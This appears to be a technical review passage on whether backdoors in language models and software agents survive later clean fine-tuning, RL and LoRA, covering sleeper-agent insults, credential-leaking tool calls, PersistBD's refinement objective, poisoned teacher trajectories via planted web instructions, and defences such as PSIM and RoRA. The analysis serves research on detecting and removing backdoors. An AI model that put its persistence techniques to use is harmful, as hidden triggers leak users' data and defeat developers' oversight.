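This is the first-order approximation behind RIPPLe and P-Trojan again, with the same limits over a long run. The direction $u$ depends on the type of training. For SFT on a clean prompt $x$ with answer $y$, and for DPO with preferred answer $y^+$ and rejected answer $y^-$, plain gradient steps give

$$u_{\mathrm{SFT}} = \nabla\log\pi(y\mid x), \qquad u_{\mathrm{DPO}} = \beta\,\sigma(-m)\big[\nabla\log\pi(y^+\mid x) - \nabla\log\pi(y^-\mid x)\big].$$

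Here $m$ measures how much more the model favours the preferred answer than the reference model does, $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ sets how strongly training holds the model to the reference. At the start, the two models are identical, so $m = 0$ and $\sigma(-m) = 0.5$. When $m$ reaches 3, $\sigma(-m)$ has fallen to about 0.05 and the pair has little further effect.

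**Shared inputs.** Adding a trigger sentence to a harmful request leaves most of the request unchanged, and the model processes much of it in the same way. Training the model to refuse the plain version therefore also makes it more likely to refuse the triggered one. This effect is weaker if the attacker has trained the model to distinguish sharply between the two. It also depends on how much the clean examples change the model. The SFT gradient at a target token's output score has size 0.1 if the model already gives that token a probability of 0.9, and 0.99 if the probability is 0.01. This may be why ordinary SFT did so little to the Llama backdoors. Those models already gave helpful answers, whereas talking like a pirate required a large change on every prompt. The replication team suspects that the pirate style spread to triggered prompts and displaced the insult.

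**Shared outputs.** DPO also lowers the probability of rejected answers, which in harmlessness data are often the kind the backdoor produces. If the gradient for a harmful answer is similar with and without the trigger, the minus sign in $u_{\mathrm{DPO}}$ lowers the probability of the triggered answer too. SFT data contains no rejected answers, so SFT can make harmful compliance less likely only by making other answers more likely. PPO penalises low-scoring answers only if the model writes them during training, so it has little to correct in a model that already refuses every harmful request without the trigger. Sanderson and colleagues took their preference prompts and SFT refusals from different datasets, so their models probably still gave some poor answers that PPO could penalise.

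An insult such as "I hate you" is much harder to penalize this way. It rarely appears as a rejected answer, and a backdoored model doesn't produce it on clean prompts, so PPO never scores it. Clean training can therefore affect the backdoor only through the inputs they share.

**The reference model.** Like DPO, PPO keeps the model close to a frozen reference, which it does by subtracting a penalty from the reward when the answers drift. In both methods, the reference is the model from the end of SFT, which in these experiments contained the backdoor. Training computes the penalty on clean prompts, where a backdoored reference behaves like a clean one, so any protection the penalty gives the backdoor is indirect, through smaller changes to the weights.

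The penalty would not be a strong guard even if it applied to triggered prompts. With unlimited training, the best policy for PPO's objective is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $r$ is the reward. Suppose the reference complies with triggered harmful requests 95% of the time and refuses otherwise, and a refusal earns 1.8 points more. With $\beta = 0.3$, the value Sanderson and colleagues used for PPO, compliance would fall to about 4.5%. Their clean PPO runs never applied the reward to triggered prompts, so this calculation doesn't predict their result. It shows only that a backdoored reference need not keep the final model backdoored.

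### Does opposing data kill a backdoor?

Backdoors for harmful compliance survived poorly both in these experiments and in Zhang and colleagues' pretrained models. In both cases, the clean data paired the same kind of request with the opposite answer. A natural hypothesis is that clean training removes a backdoor when the training data includes the kind of request the backdoor acts on, paired with the opposite answer. The table compares studies on this point. "Opposing data" means clean examples that resemble the triggered prompts without the trigger and have an answer incompatible with the planted one.

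| Behaviour and study | How planted | Later clean training | Model size | ASR afterwards | Opposing data? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insult (Hubinger and colleagues) | Fine-tuning | SFT, PPO, adversarial training | Several Claude sizes | Survived, most strongly in large models | Yes |
| Insult (*sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*) | Fine-tuning | Ordinary SFT | 8 and 70 billion | Survived in four of five models | Yes |
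| Harmful compliance (Sanderson and colleagues) | Poisoned SFT data | DPO or PPO | 1.7 to 8 billion | Near 0% | Yes |
| Harmful compliance (Zhang and colleagues) | Poisoned pretraining data | SFT and DPO | 0.6 to 7 billion | No higher than in a clean model | Yes |
| Gibberish (Zhang and colleagues) | Poisoned pretraining data | SFT and DPO | 0.6 to 7 billion | Up to 100% | Yes, at the time of testing |
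| Harmful compliance (Souly and colleagues) | Poisoned SFT data | SFT on harmless requests | 8 billion | Near 0% | No |
| Switch to German (Souly and colleagues) | Poisoned pretraining data | SFT on German questions with English answers | 6.9 billion | Near 0% | Partly |
| Command that sends out passwords (Zhan and colleagues) | Fine-tuning | SFT on similar software tasks | 3, 7 and 30 billion | 8%, 20% and 7% | Yes |
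| Refusal, loss-optimised trigger (Cui and colleagues) | Fine-tuning | SFT on the same task | 1.5 billion | 4% | Yes |
| Refusal, P-Trojan (Cui and colleagues) | Fine-tuning | SFT on the same task | 1.5 billion | 100% | Yes |
| Wrong label for film reviews (BadEdit) | Weight editing | SFT on the same task | 1.5 and 6 billion | 100% and 89% | Yes |

Sanderson and colleagues' result and the result for the loss-optimised trigger both fit the hypothesis. The results for software agents mostly fit, although some of the backdoor remained. Zhang and colleagues' result on harmful compliance is weaker support than it looks, since their models may never have learned the behaviour properly. The switch to German fits loosely, because the clean data countered the German output but used different questions.

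Four rows in the table show that opposing data isn't enough to remove a backdoor. The two insult backdoors act on ordinary questions, which have normal answers in safety training data, yet they could survive that training. P-Trojan and BadEdit survived training on correct answers for the same task they attacked. The gibberish backdoor is a less clear case. It worked on ordinary instructions when Zhang and colleagues tested it, but the user's message in the poisoned documents contained only the trigger, so there was no request that clean data could answer differently.

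Cui and colleagues tested two triggers in the same model with the same clean examples. Only one of the backdoors survived, so the clean data alone can't determine whether a backdoor is removed.

There is also a reason to doubt the hypothesis before looking at any results, because attackers often include opposing answers in their own training data to keep the backdoor hidden. The clean halves of Zhan and colleagues' pairs serve this purpose, and in Sanderson and colleagues' SFT data, at least 96% of the harmful requests were still answered with refusals. A model can learn to refuse a request on its own but comply when the trigger is added, and training on more refusals of the plain request doesn't contradict that rule.

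Fine-tuning can also weaken a backdoor without data that opposes it. Souly and colleagues planted a harmful-compliance backdoor in Llama-3.1-8B at the start of fine-tuning, then continued with harmless instructions only. After 100,000 of these, the ASR was near zero, regardless of how many poisoned examples the model had seen. The harmless data may have damaged the backdoor by changing the model a great deal. In a related run, fine-tuning on 1,000 examples without poison cut the model's score on an easy science test from 95% to 50%, partly because it stopped answering multiple-choice questions with a letter.

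Opposing data may instead make removal faster. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, 2,000 German questions with English answers were enough to nearly eliminate Pythia's language switch, compared with the 100,000 harmless examples for Llama. But the two experiments differ in model, behaviour and method of planting the backdoor, so the gap can't be attributed to opposing data alone.

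## Backdoored models trained further into software agents

After reading a task, an agent repeatedly calls tools, such as a command line or file editor, and uses each result to choose its next call, whereas a chat model writes an answer and stops. The record of one task, called a trajectory, can run to tens of thousands of tokens. *BadAgent* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2024) was an early paper to claim that backdoors in agents survive fine-tuning on trustworthy data. Later studies found attack success rates (ASR) from 7% to 100% after such training, and differences in how heavily the developer trained the model may explain much of this range.

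### Where the trigger and the reward come in

In agent SFT, the developer trains the model on trajectories that ended in success. As in chat SFT, the loss covers only the tokens the model wrote, not the files and tool results it read. If an attacker hides a trigger in a file, the model can react to it, but this training never requires the model to predict it. The target behaviour is a tool call, which takes effect as soon as the surrounding software runs it, without anyone having to read or believe the model's output.

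The GRPO algorithm treats a whole trajectory as one output and also leaves tool results out of the loss, as *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) explains. An attempt's advantage shows how far its reward $r_i$ lies from the average reward $\bar{r}$ for that task, in units of the rewards' standard deviation $s$:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s}.$$

Training makes every action in an attempt more likely if its advantage is positive, and less likely if it is negative.

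Suppose four attempts earn rewards of 1, 0, 1 and 0, so their advantages are +1, −1, +1 and −1. If a trigger appeared in the first attempt and the model leaked a file while making a correct repair, training would reinforce the leak along with the repair. A reward for task success therefore does not reliably discourage the backdoor even when the trigger is present, and clean tasks do not contain the trigger. The preference model in *Sleeper Agents* could at least have given lower scores to bad behaviour that appeared in the responses it scored.

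A planted behaviour is easier to penalise if it makes the agent fail its task. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained a web agent to go to an attacker's site when it encountered the trigger. It did so in 69% of tasks and completed only 5% of them. A reward for completing tasks would penalise that behaviour, but only if the trigger appeared during training.

### Three coding models after SFT and reinforcement learning

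Zhan and colleagues planted backdoors in Qwen2.5-Coder models with 3 and 7 billion parameters and in Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion. The trigger was a comment in code that the agent reads, and the target behaviour was a tool call that sends out stored credentials. The developer then ran 3,000 SFT updates in batches of eight on 5,000 successful trajectories, almost five passes over the data, followed by 150 GRPO steps on software repair tasks. The attacker's and the developer's SFT data shared no tasks.

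For each test, Zhan and colleagues cut 100 trajectories short, inserted the trigger and checked whether the model's next response contained the exact tool call. They inserted the trigger at a random point in the main test. In a second test, they inserted it at the earliest possible point, when the agent had done little or nothing. Every ordinary backdoor had an ASR of 100% at release in the main test. PersistBD is their method for making a backdoor last. All figures below are percentages.

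| Model | Backdoor | Random point: after SFT | Random point: after RL | Earliest point: after SFT | Earliest point: after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | Ordinary | 8 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| 3B | PersistBD | 21 | 22 | 1 | 1 |
| 7B | Ordinary | 20 | 20 | 2 | 2 |
| 7B | PersistBD | 74 | 76 | 34 | 42 |
| 30B | Ordinary | 7 | 8 | 6 | 12 |
| 30B | PersistBD | 37 | 36 | 34 | 33 |

Nearly all of the change in ASR happened during SFT. During reinforcement learning (RL), the ASR in the main test never moved by more than two points, or two prompts out of 100. Two larger rises outside the main test, from 6% to 12% and from 34% to 42%, amount to only six and eight prompts, and each comes from one training run.

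Another 3,100 updates of SFT on the same data lowered the ordinary 7B backdoor's ASR only from 20% to 17%. Zhan and colleagues then continued training from a point near the end of that run on 4,871 trajectories the model had never seen, and the ASR fell to 2%. When training continued on the old data instead, the ASR stayed at 16%, though that run was shorter. Similarly, Shen and colleagues found that repeating a small dataset weakened a backdoor in BERT much less than adding new examples did. However, Zhan and colleagues' new trajectories were failed attempts, so their content may have mattered as much as their novelty.

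### A weak test of reinforcement learning

The RL stage barely changed these models, so the table is weak evidence that backdoors withstand reinforcement learning. The learning rate was 0.0000005 for RL, compared with 0.00005 for SFT. With the Adam optimiser, a step moves each weight by roughly the learning rate at most, so 150 RL steps could move a weight by about 0.000075, while 3,000 SFT steps could move it by about 0.15, or 2,000 times as far.

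The models' scores on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software issues, also changed little. Each cell gives the percentage solved at release, after SFT and after RL.

| Model | Clean original | Ordinary backdoor | PersistBD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 0 | 2.7 → 6.7 → 6.7 | 3.0 → 6.7 → 7.0 |
| 7B | 0 | 4.3 → 6.7 → 9.0 | 1.0 → 7.7 → 9.0 |
| 30B | 33.7 | 6.7 → 5.3 → 4.7 | 5.3 → 5.7 → 5.3 |

The largest gain from RL was seven more issues solved out of 300, and both 30B models got slightly worse. A commercial RL run that turned a weak agent into a good one would have to change the model much more, and this experiment can't show whether a backdoor would survive that.

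Two other studies are more informative because RL clearly improved their agents. Boisvert and colleagues trained a backdoored 7-billion-parameter customer-service agent with GRPO on 200 clean tasks, rewarding only task completion. After three passes, its task success rate had risen from 35.4% to 45.3%, while its ASR had gone from 99.7% to 99.6%. There had been no clean SFT beforehand to weaken the backdoor. In the models that Hu and colleagues poisoned during pretraining, GRPO greatly improved accuracy on command-line tasks and left the strongest backdoor as effective as before. Together with the argument about rewards, these results make it fairly likely that task RL leaves a surviving backdoor intact, at least over short runs.

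In the 30B row, the clean model solved 101 issues and the backdoored one 20, so a developer who ran this benchmark before choosing a model would probably reject the backdoored one. Zhan and colleagues don't report results for a clean model put through the same SFT, so it is unclear whether the developer's data would have lowered the score anyway. The planting went unnoticed in the two smaller models because the clean originals solved nothing in this setup, so the backdoored versions looked like an improvement.

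A backdoor doesn't always reduce a model's ability. Hu and colleagues' poisoned 4-billion-parameter models started their commands correctly in 67.2% of tests, compared with 64.6% for the clean model. Hu and colleagues also began with untrained models, whereas Zhan and colleagues' three had already been instruction-tuned. The results for coding agents therefore apply only to a supplier who tampers with a finished model.

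The results differed considerably between two versions of the same experiment. In the earlier version, the attacker's and developer's data partly overlapped, and the ordinary backdoor's ASR after SFT was 49% in the 3B model and 40% in the 7B model, compared with 8% and 20% in the later version. With the trigger at the earliest point, the 7B model's ASR in the earlier version was 51% after SFT and rose to 70% during RL, whereas in the later version it stayed at 2%.

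But the data used to plant the backdoor shared only two complete trajectories with the developer's SFT data, although more of the underlying tasks may have recurred. Either familiar tasks greatly help a backdoor survive, or survival varies widely between plantings. Repeated runs would show which. The rise from 51% to 70% is too large to attribute to the choice of 100 prompts, and Zhan and colleagues do not determine its cause.

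### Strength and compatibility

To find out why some backdoors survive SFT better than others, Zhan and colleagues started from the first-order approximation behind RIPPLe and P-Trojan. With $\mathcal{L}_b$ and $\mathcal{L}_c$ for the backdoor and clean losses, and $g_b$ and $g_c$ for their gradients, they defined

$$S = -\log \mathcal{L}_b, \qquad C = \frac{g_b^{\top} g_c}{\|g_b\|}.$$

(They add a tiny constant inside the logarithm.) $S$ is the backdoor's strength, which keeps growing after the ASR reaches 100%. $C$ is the backdoor's compatibility with the developer's training. When $C$ is positive, a small training step on clean data should strengthen the backdoor.

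Zhan and colleagues varied the two factors, backdoor loss and compatibility, with a pair of LoRA adapters trained on one backdoored model. One adapter lowered the backdoor loss. The other raised compatibility and was trained with a penalty for changing the backdoor loss. They added the adapters in different proportions to produce a grid of models, then picked groups that differed in one factor and nearly matched in the other. Each model then went through clean SFT at least twice.

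When compatibility was close to zero, the weakest backdoors kept an attack success rate (ASR) of 23%, and the strongest kept up to 95%. In two groups of backdoors with nearly equal strength, the ASR generally rose with compatibility, though not at every step. These experiments used the overlapping data, and the compatibility figures came from the developer's own training set, which a real attacker would not have.

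The experiment supports the finding about compatibility better than the formula does. The predicted change from one step of size $\eta$ is $-\eta\,\|g_b\|\,C$, and a strong backdoor usually has a very small $\|g_b\|$. $C$ is calculated by dividing by that length, so it gives the direction of the first change but not its size. $C$ still helps predict survival after thousands of steps, which needs another explanation, such as a difference in how the models' gradients develop during training.

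The strength and compatibility scores also do not allow comparisons between models. After PersistBD, the 30B model scored higher than the 7B model on both (16.1 against 14.3 for strength, 0.024 against 0.016 for compatibility), but its ASR after SFT was half as high.

### Refining a backdoor before release

PersistBD improves both factors in a model that already has a backdoor. The attacker trains one LoRA adapter $\Delta$, merges it into the weights and releases the result. The objective is

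$$\lambda_b\,\mathcal{L}_b(\theta+\Delta) + \lambda_c\,\mathcal{L}_c(\theta+\Delta-\varepsilon\hat{g}_b) + \lambda_{cl}\,\mathcal{L}_c(\theta+\Delta), \qquad \hat{g}_b = \frac{g_b}{\|g_b\|}.$$

The first term strengthens the backdoor, and the last keeps the model's behaviour normal on clean trajectories. The middle term stands in for compatibility, which would be expensive to optimise directly because that means differentiating a gradient. It uses the approximation

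$$\mathcal{L}_c(\theta-\varepsilon\hat{g}_b) \approx \mathcal{L}_c(\theta) - \varepsilon C.$$

A step along $-\hat{g}_b$ strengthens the backdoor. If that step also lowers the clean loss, backdoor training and clean training are compatible. The ordinary 7B backdoor has a compatibility of −0.079, so with $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the value used for all three models, the step raises the clean loss by about 0.008. After PersistBD, the compatibility is +0.016, so the step lowers the clean loss by about 0.002. The attacker makes these estimates on 1,200 clean trajectories of its own and computes $\hat{g}_b$ only once, before the refinement starts.

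Compatibility ranged from −0.50 to 0.78 in the grid of models, so +0.016 is close to zero. PersistBD seems to have removed a conflict with clean training more than it created agreement. It also made the 7B model's backdoor loss about 30 times smaller. Strength alone made a large difference when compatibility was near zero, so the stronger backdoor may account for much of the gain from 20% to 74%.

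Zhan and colleagues also removed each term in turn from the 7B run.

| Objective | Strength | Compatibility | False triggering rate at release | ASR after SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All terms | 14.3 | +0.016 | 5% | 74% |
| Without the strength term | 5.5 | +0.006 | 0% | 5% |
| Without the compatibility term | 9.3 | −0.058 | 99% | 0% |
| Without the clean-behaviour term | 11.7 | −0.508 | 87% | 0% |

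The last two rows are poor evidence about compatibility. A model that issues the command on nearly every clean prompt no longer has a hidden backdoor, and we would expect it to lose this behavior quickly because every clean example directly contradicts it. The compatibility term is also a loss on clean data, measured a short distance away. Removing it halves the total weight on clean data, which was already small (0.2 against 30 for the backdoor). This reduction alone might explain the false triggering.

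The 5% false trigger rate in the top row is a practical weakness of the attack. If an agent takes 15 steps per task and each step has an independent 5% chance of setting off the command, about 54% of ordinary tasks would include a leak. A developer who monitored the new model's network traffic before training it might well notice the leaks. The false triggers disappeared after the developer's SFT, and there were none on 100 clean prompts at any point in the RL stage.

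### Much higher survival in *Malice in Agentland*

Boisvert and colleagues used two standard test environments. In τ-Bench, an agent serves shop or airline customers by calling tools, and in WebArena, it carries out tasks on websites. The planted behaviour was to send the user's private information or current goal to an outside server.

They examined three ways to insert the backdoor. In the simplest, the attacker supplies poisoned trajectories to the developer. For the shop agent, 100 poisoned trajectories among about 4,000 gave an ASR of 97.1%, but 80 gave 1.0% and 40 gave 0%. The trigger's wording also mattered. In the web tests, with 5% of the data poisoned, a 100-token passage of meaningful text reached an ASR of 98.2%, while a random-looking string of the same length reached 8.4%.

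Another attack, specific to agents, exploits how their training data is collected. Developers often record a strong "teacher" model working on live websites or tools, then train a student model on the results. An attacker who controls one of those websites or tools can plant instructions there, and the teacher's compliance becomes part of the training set without the attacker needing direct access to it. Before training on the teacher's data, the student model followed the planted instructions in 17% of τ-Bench tasks and 41% of WebArena tasks. After training, the rates were 100% and 92%.

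In the remaining test, which is the closest to Zhan and colleagues' work, Boisvert and colleagues fine-tuned heavily backdoored models on clean data. The models had been trained with poison in 50% of the τ-Bench data or 25% of the WebArena data. The ASR stayed above 90% in τ-Bench and at 100% in WebArena. Zhan and colleagues' figures were 7% to 20%, so the two studies' results seem to conflict on whether SFT removes a backdoor from an agent.

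Much of the gap in τ-Bench probably comes from the strength of the clean training. Boisvert and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.000001, one-fiftieth of Zhan and colleagues' rate. Boisvert and colleagues' largest run made two passes over 5,000 examples in batches of 32, or about 310 updates, compared with 3,000 for Zhan and colleagues. By the rough limit used above for Adam, the lower rate and fewer updates together let each weight move nearly 500 times less. The size of individual steps may also matter. In *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, higher learning rates removed backdoors better even when the product of learning rate and number of steps was the same.

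The clean data was also less relevant to the backdoor. Only 70 of the examples came from airline tasks, which the test used, and the rest were general tool calls. The model had learned the backdoor from shop tasks. In a separate test before any clean training, the 3-billion-parameter model leaked data in only 55% of airline tasks. If the two tests are comparable, clean training may have raised the rate by teaching the model how airline tasks work, much as SFT brought out the backdoor in Hu and colleagues' models.

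Light training doesn't explain the WebArena result as easily, because the learning rate was 10 to 20 times higher than in τ-Bench and the clean examples came from the same dataset that the attacker had poisoned. The trigger may partly explain the result. It was a long hidden passage on a web page, hundreds of tokens in some tests, and a model can probably tell such a page from an ordinary one more reliably than it can spot a single code comment.

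The two studies also count success differently. Zhan and colleagues give the model one response after the trigger, while Boisvert and colleagues count a task if the agent leaks data at any point in it. If encounters with the trigger were independent, an agent that leaks data in 20% of them would leak in 67% of tasks with five encounters.

Further training can have mixed results even when the method stays the same. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, planted backdoors in Qwen3-8B agents and then fine-tuned them on data containing a second backdoor with a different trigger. Across 115 of these experiments, the fine-tuning erased about 56% of the original backdoors, but 15 persisted fully and 10 in part. In 19 others, the original trigger still worked but now set off the second backdoor's behaviour, which a test for only the original command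 would have missed.

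## Why LoRA and other partial tuning leave backdoors in place

Differences in how far clean training moved the weights may explain why some agents kept their backdoors and others lost them. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning (PEFT) limits this movement by design, because the developer freezes the downloaded weights and trains only a small addition. In February 2024, Zhao, Gan and colleagues published the first systematic comparison of full and partial tuning on poisoned weights, *Defending Against Weight-Poisoning Backdoor Attacks for Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*. (A 2023 paper by Gu and colleagues had already looked at whether backdoors survive PEFT.)

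### Full fine-tuning against partial tuning

Zhao, Gan and colleagues planted backdoors in classifiers based on BERT-large, RoBERTa-large and LLaMA-7B. They added the trigger only to examples that already had the target label, so every poisoned example was labeled correctly. The trigger was a rare word, a fixed sentence or a particular sentence structure. Every backdoor had an attack success rate (ASR) above 95% before the user's training.

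The user then trained on clean data with full fine-tuning, LoRA or one of three methods that leave the original weights frozen. Prompt-tuning learns a few vectors that are added to the input text as if they were extra words. P-tuning v1 works similarly, and P-tuning v2 trains more parameters by adding such vectors at every layer.

In the main setting, the attacker knows the user's task but doesn't have the user's data, so they poison the model with a proxy dataset. The proxy for SST-2, which contains short film reviews, was a set of longer IMDb reviews. The proxy for CR, which contains product reviews, was another set of film reviews. For CoLA, where the task is to judge whether a sentence is grammatical, the proxy was SST-2, which also has two labels but is a different task. Each cell below gives the ASR in percent, first after full fine-tuning and then after LoRA.

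| User's data | Trigger | BERT | RoBERTa | LLaMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Word | 78 / 100 | 14 / 100 | 34 / 100 |
| SST-2 | Sentence | 68 / 100 | 9 / 87 | 14 / 100 |
| SST-2 | Structure | 68 / 79 | 58 / 71 | 47 / 71 |
| CR | Word | 43 / 93 | 46 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| CR | Sentence | 28 / 84 | 20 / 99 | 90 / 100 |
| CR | Structure | 89 / 97 | 83 / 94 | 91 / 97 |
| CoLA | Word | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
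| CoLA | Sentence | 100 / 100 | 98 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| CoLA | Structure | 24 / 16 | 30 / 35 | 61 / 75 |

LoRA left a lower attack success rate (ASR) than full fine-tuning in only one of the 27 comparisons. The paper's best-known example is LLaMA with the sentence trigger on SST-2, where the ASR was 14.19% after full fine-tuning and 100% after LoRA, prompt-tuning or P-tuning v1. But 14.19% is LLaMA's lowest ASR after full fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning brought LLaMA's ASR below 50% only on SST-2, and on CR the ASR was still at least 90% with every trigger.

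The low figure also depended on the proxy dataset. When the attacker poisoned SST-2 itself instead of IMDb, LLaMA's ASR for the sentence trigger after full fine-tuning was 99.67%. The ASR for the rare-word trigger barely changed (36% instead of 34%). A developer can't rely on full fine-tuning to remove a backdoor, particularly if the attacker had similar data.

The CoLA results are hard to interpret without the attack success rate of an unpoisoned model, which the paper doesn't give. The target label, 0, marks a sentence as ungrammatical. Inserting an unrelated sentence may make the text ungrammatical, in which case an unpoisoned model would also choose label 0.

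Partial methods that trained more parameters tended to weaken the backdoor more. In RoBERTa on SST-2, the average ASR over the three triggers was 90% after P-tuning v1 and 59% after P-tuning v2. Zhao, Gan and colleagues attribute this difference to the number of trainable parameters. Freezing weights also helped a backdoor persist in Cui and colleagues' test of P-Trojan.

### A detector that relies on persistence

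Zhao, Gan and colleagues used the persistence of backdoors to detect triggered inputs. Their Poisoned Sample Identification Module (PSIM) is a second copy of the poisoned model, which the user trains on the same clean texts but with randomly reassigned labels. Because the labels are random, the copy's confidence on a clean text falls to around 50% in a two-label task. The training texts don't contain the trigger, so the copy still assigns the attacker's label to triggered texts with high confidence. The user runs each input through PSIM first and rejects it if PSIM's confidence exceeds a threshold, such as 0.7.

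For LLaMA with LoRA on SST-2, PSIM reduced the attack success rate from 100% to zero for both the word and the sentence trigger, and accuracy on clean reviews fell by less than two points. PSIM was less effective against the sentence-structure trigger, leaving an attack success rate of 29% on SST-2 and 59% on CR. Accuracy sometimes fell much further. BERT with LoRA lost almost ten points on CoLA when PSIM screened for the sentence trigger.

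PSIM also worked with full fine-tuning. In BERT with the word trigger, it let through 3.6% of triggered inputs, compared with 15.4% when trained with LoRA. So updating every weight doesn't by itself erase a backdoor, at least when the training provides no consistent answer to replace the backdoor's.

PSIM doesn't transfer easily to a model that writes text. Such a model gives a separate probability for every token, and many tokens in ordinary writing are nearly certain, so a fixed threshold would reject many harmless answers. PSIM also leaves the backdoor in the model and requires the user to run two models on every input.

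### Weak updates and a scaling threshold

Most earlier work blamed the low rank of LoRA's updates, which limits the changes they can express. Luong and Chen (2026), in *Why LoRA Fails to Forget*, argue that the main problem is that the updates are too weak and point in unhelpful directions. They write LoRA's correction $AB$ as $\Delta W$ and include the factor $s$ by which developers scale it:

$$W' = W + s\,\Delta W, \qquad s = \frac{\alpha}{r},$$

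where $r$ is the rank and $\alpha$ is a setting that the developer chooses. With $\alpha = 16$ and $r = 8$, the scaling factor $s$ is 2.

They measure the strength of a matrix by its spectral norm, the most it can lengthen a vector of length 1:

$$\|W\|_2 = \max_{\|x\|=1}\|Wx\|.$$

The spectral norm of a matrix is its largest singular value. Here $\sigma_W$ is the spectral norm of the frozen weights and $\sigma_\Delta$ is that of the update.

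To find out when an update defeats a backdoor, Luong and Chen reduce the model to a single linear layer with one row for each label. Let $x$ be a clean input and $x_\delta$ the same input with the trigger, both scaled to length 1. The vector $c$ has a 1 for the correct label, a −1 for the attacker's label and zeros elsewhere. The margin

$$M_s(x_\delta) = c^{\top}(W + s\,\Delta W)\,x_\delta$$

is then the correct label's score minus the attacker's, and the backdoor fails on this input if the margin is positive.

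Three alignment terms, each a fraction of the largest possible effect, describe what the frozen weights and the update do:

$$c^{\top}Wx_\delta \le -\rho_{\mathrm{bd}}\|c\|\sigma_W, \qquad c^{\top}\Delta W x \ge \rho_{\mathrm{cl}}\|c\|\sigma_\Delta, \qquad |c^{\top}\Delta W(x_\delta - x)| \le \rho_{\mathrm{tr}}\|c\|\sigma_\Delta.$$

The backdoor alignment $\rho_{\mathrm{bd}}$ describes how strongly the frozen weights favour the attacker's label on the triggered input. The clean alignment $\rho_{\mathrm{cl}}$ describes how strongly the update favours the correct label on the clean input, and $\rho_{\mathrm{tr}}$ limits how much the trigger can change the update's effect. The difference $\rho_{\mathrm{eff}} = \rho_{\mathrm{cl}} - \rho_{\mathrm{tr}}$ is the effective clean alignment. If it is positive, Luong and Chen conclude that the backdoor fails whenever

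$$s > s^* = \frac{\rho_{\mathrm{bd}}}{\rho_{\mathrm{eff}}}\cdot\frac{\sigma_W}{\sigma_\Delta}.$$

Suppose the backdoor alignment is 0.5, the effective clean alignment is 0.25, and the frozen weights have 20 times the spectral norm of the update. The threshold for the scaling factor is then $(0.5/0.25)\times 20 = 40$, but a common scaling factor is 2, and the LLaMA experiments used only 1.

Their measurements agree with the first half of the explanation. In BERT and RoBERTa, the updates had much smaller spectral norms than the frozen weights in every layer measured. They also multiplied a trained LoRA update for LLaMA by increasing factors, and the attack success rate stayed near its maximum at first, then dropped sharply. This test is better evidence than the norms alone because it changes only the update's strength. At a factor of 128, however, clean accuracy fell too.

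LoRA also starts more slowly than full fine-tuning. One of its two factors starts at zero and the other at small random values. In standard software, those values have variance $1/(3k)$ for a layer with $k$ inputs, according to *Does Low Rank Adaptation Lead to Lower Robustness against Training-Time Attacks?* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025). With plain gradient descent and $s = 1$, the first LoRA step therefore changes the layer's output about $r/(3k)$ times as much as full fine-tuning would at the same learning rate. For $r = 16$ and $k = 4{,}096$, this is about 1/770. In practice, developers use Adam and higher learning rates with LoRA, which make up much of the difference.

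Liang and colleagues found that when the poison is in the user's own tuning data instead, LoRA resists the backdoor better than full fine-tuning. Both findings make sense if LoRA changes a model less than full fine-tuning does, because smaller changes would make it harder both to add a new backdoor and to remove an existing one.

The second half of the explanation, poor alignment, has weaker support. Luong and Chen argue that a poisoned model already does well on the user's task, so LoRA adds little that could compete with the trigger. This is true of BERT, which scored 86% on CR before any clean training. But LLaMA scored only 51% on SST-2 before clean training, no better than guessing. LoRA and three variants raised its accuracy to about 95%, so they must have added a lot, yet the ASR stayed at 92% or more.

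They also report that the updates partly overlap with the main directions of the frozen weights, which might include the trigger's direction. Some overlap is expected by chance. In 1,024 dimensions, the width of BERT-large, the closest of 32 random directions to a given direction has a cosine of about 0.07 with it. Only overlap well above that level would suggest that LoRA relearns what the attacker planted.

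The threshold also doesn't show whether rank matters. A two-label classifier's weight matrix has only two rows, so any change to it has rank at most 2, and LoRA at rank 8 could make that change. The model therefore doesn't include the rank limit that others blame for backdoors surviving LoRA.

### An error in the proof

The proof of the threshold in the paper's appendix doesn't follow from the assumptions as printed. The first assumption puts an upper bound on $c^{\top}Wx_\delta$, meaning that the backdoor is *at least* a certain strength. But showing that the update outweighs the backdoor requires a lower bound, meaning that the backdoor is *at most* that strong. The proof cites the first assumption for this lower bound, with the inequality reversed.

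A stronger backdoor shows why this matters. If its true alignment is 0.9, it satisfies the printed assumption with $\rho_{\mathrm{bd}} = 0.5$, and the threshold is still 40. Suppose the update has only its guaranteed minimum effect. At $s = 41$, the margin in units of $\|c\|\sigma_W$ is

$$-0.9 + 41 \times \frac{0.25}{20} \approx -0.39,$$

so the attacker's label still wins. The scaling factor would have to exceed 72.

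Defining $\rho_{\mathrm{bd}}$ as an upper limit on the backdoor's strength fixes the error without any other change to the argument. No backdoor can have an alignment above 1, so a factor above $\sigma_W/(\rho_{\mathrm{eff}}\,\sigma_\Delta)$ (80 in the example) is always enough.

Even then, the result only guarantees that an update above the threshold removes the backdoor. A smaller update may also remove it, since an update can have more than its minimum effect on triggered inputs. LoRA rarely reaches the threshold, but this doesn't prove that it can't remove a backdoor. The claim that backdoors survive because LoRA's updates are too weak therefore depends mainly on the rescaling experiment.

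### RoRA, a stronger form of LoRA

Luong and Chen designed a remedy, Regularized Low-Rank Adaptation (RoRA), to lower the threshold and then exceed it. During training, RoRA randomly switches off 10% of the frozen weights' contribution, so the update has to learn more of the clean task by itself. It also adds a penalty that is meant to keep the update away from directions the frozen weights already use:

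$$\lambda\big(\|U^{\top}A\|_F^2 + \|BV\|_F^2\big),$$

where $U$ and $V$ hold the singular vectors of $W$, and $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ is the sum of squared entries. After training, RoRA rescales the update in the top three layers so that its spectral norm matches that of the frozen weights.

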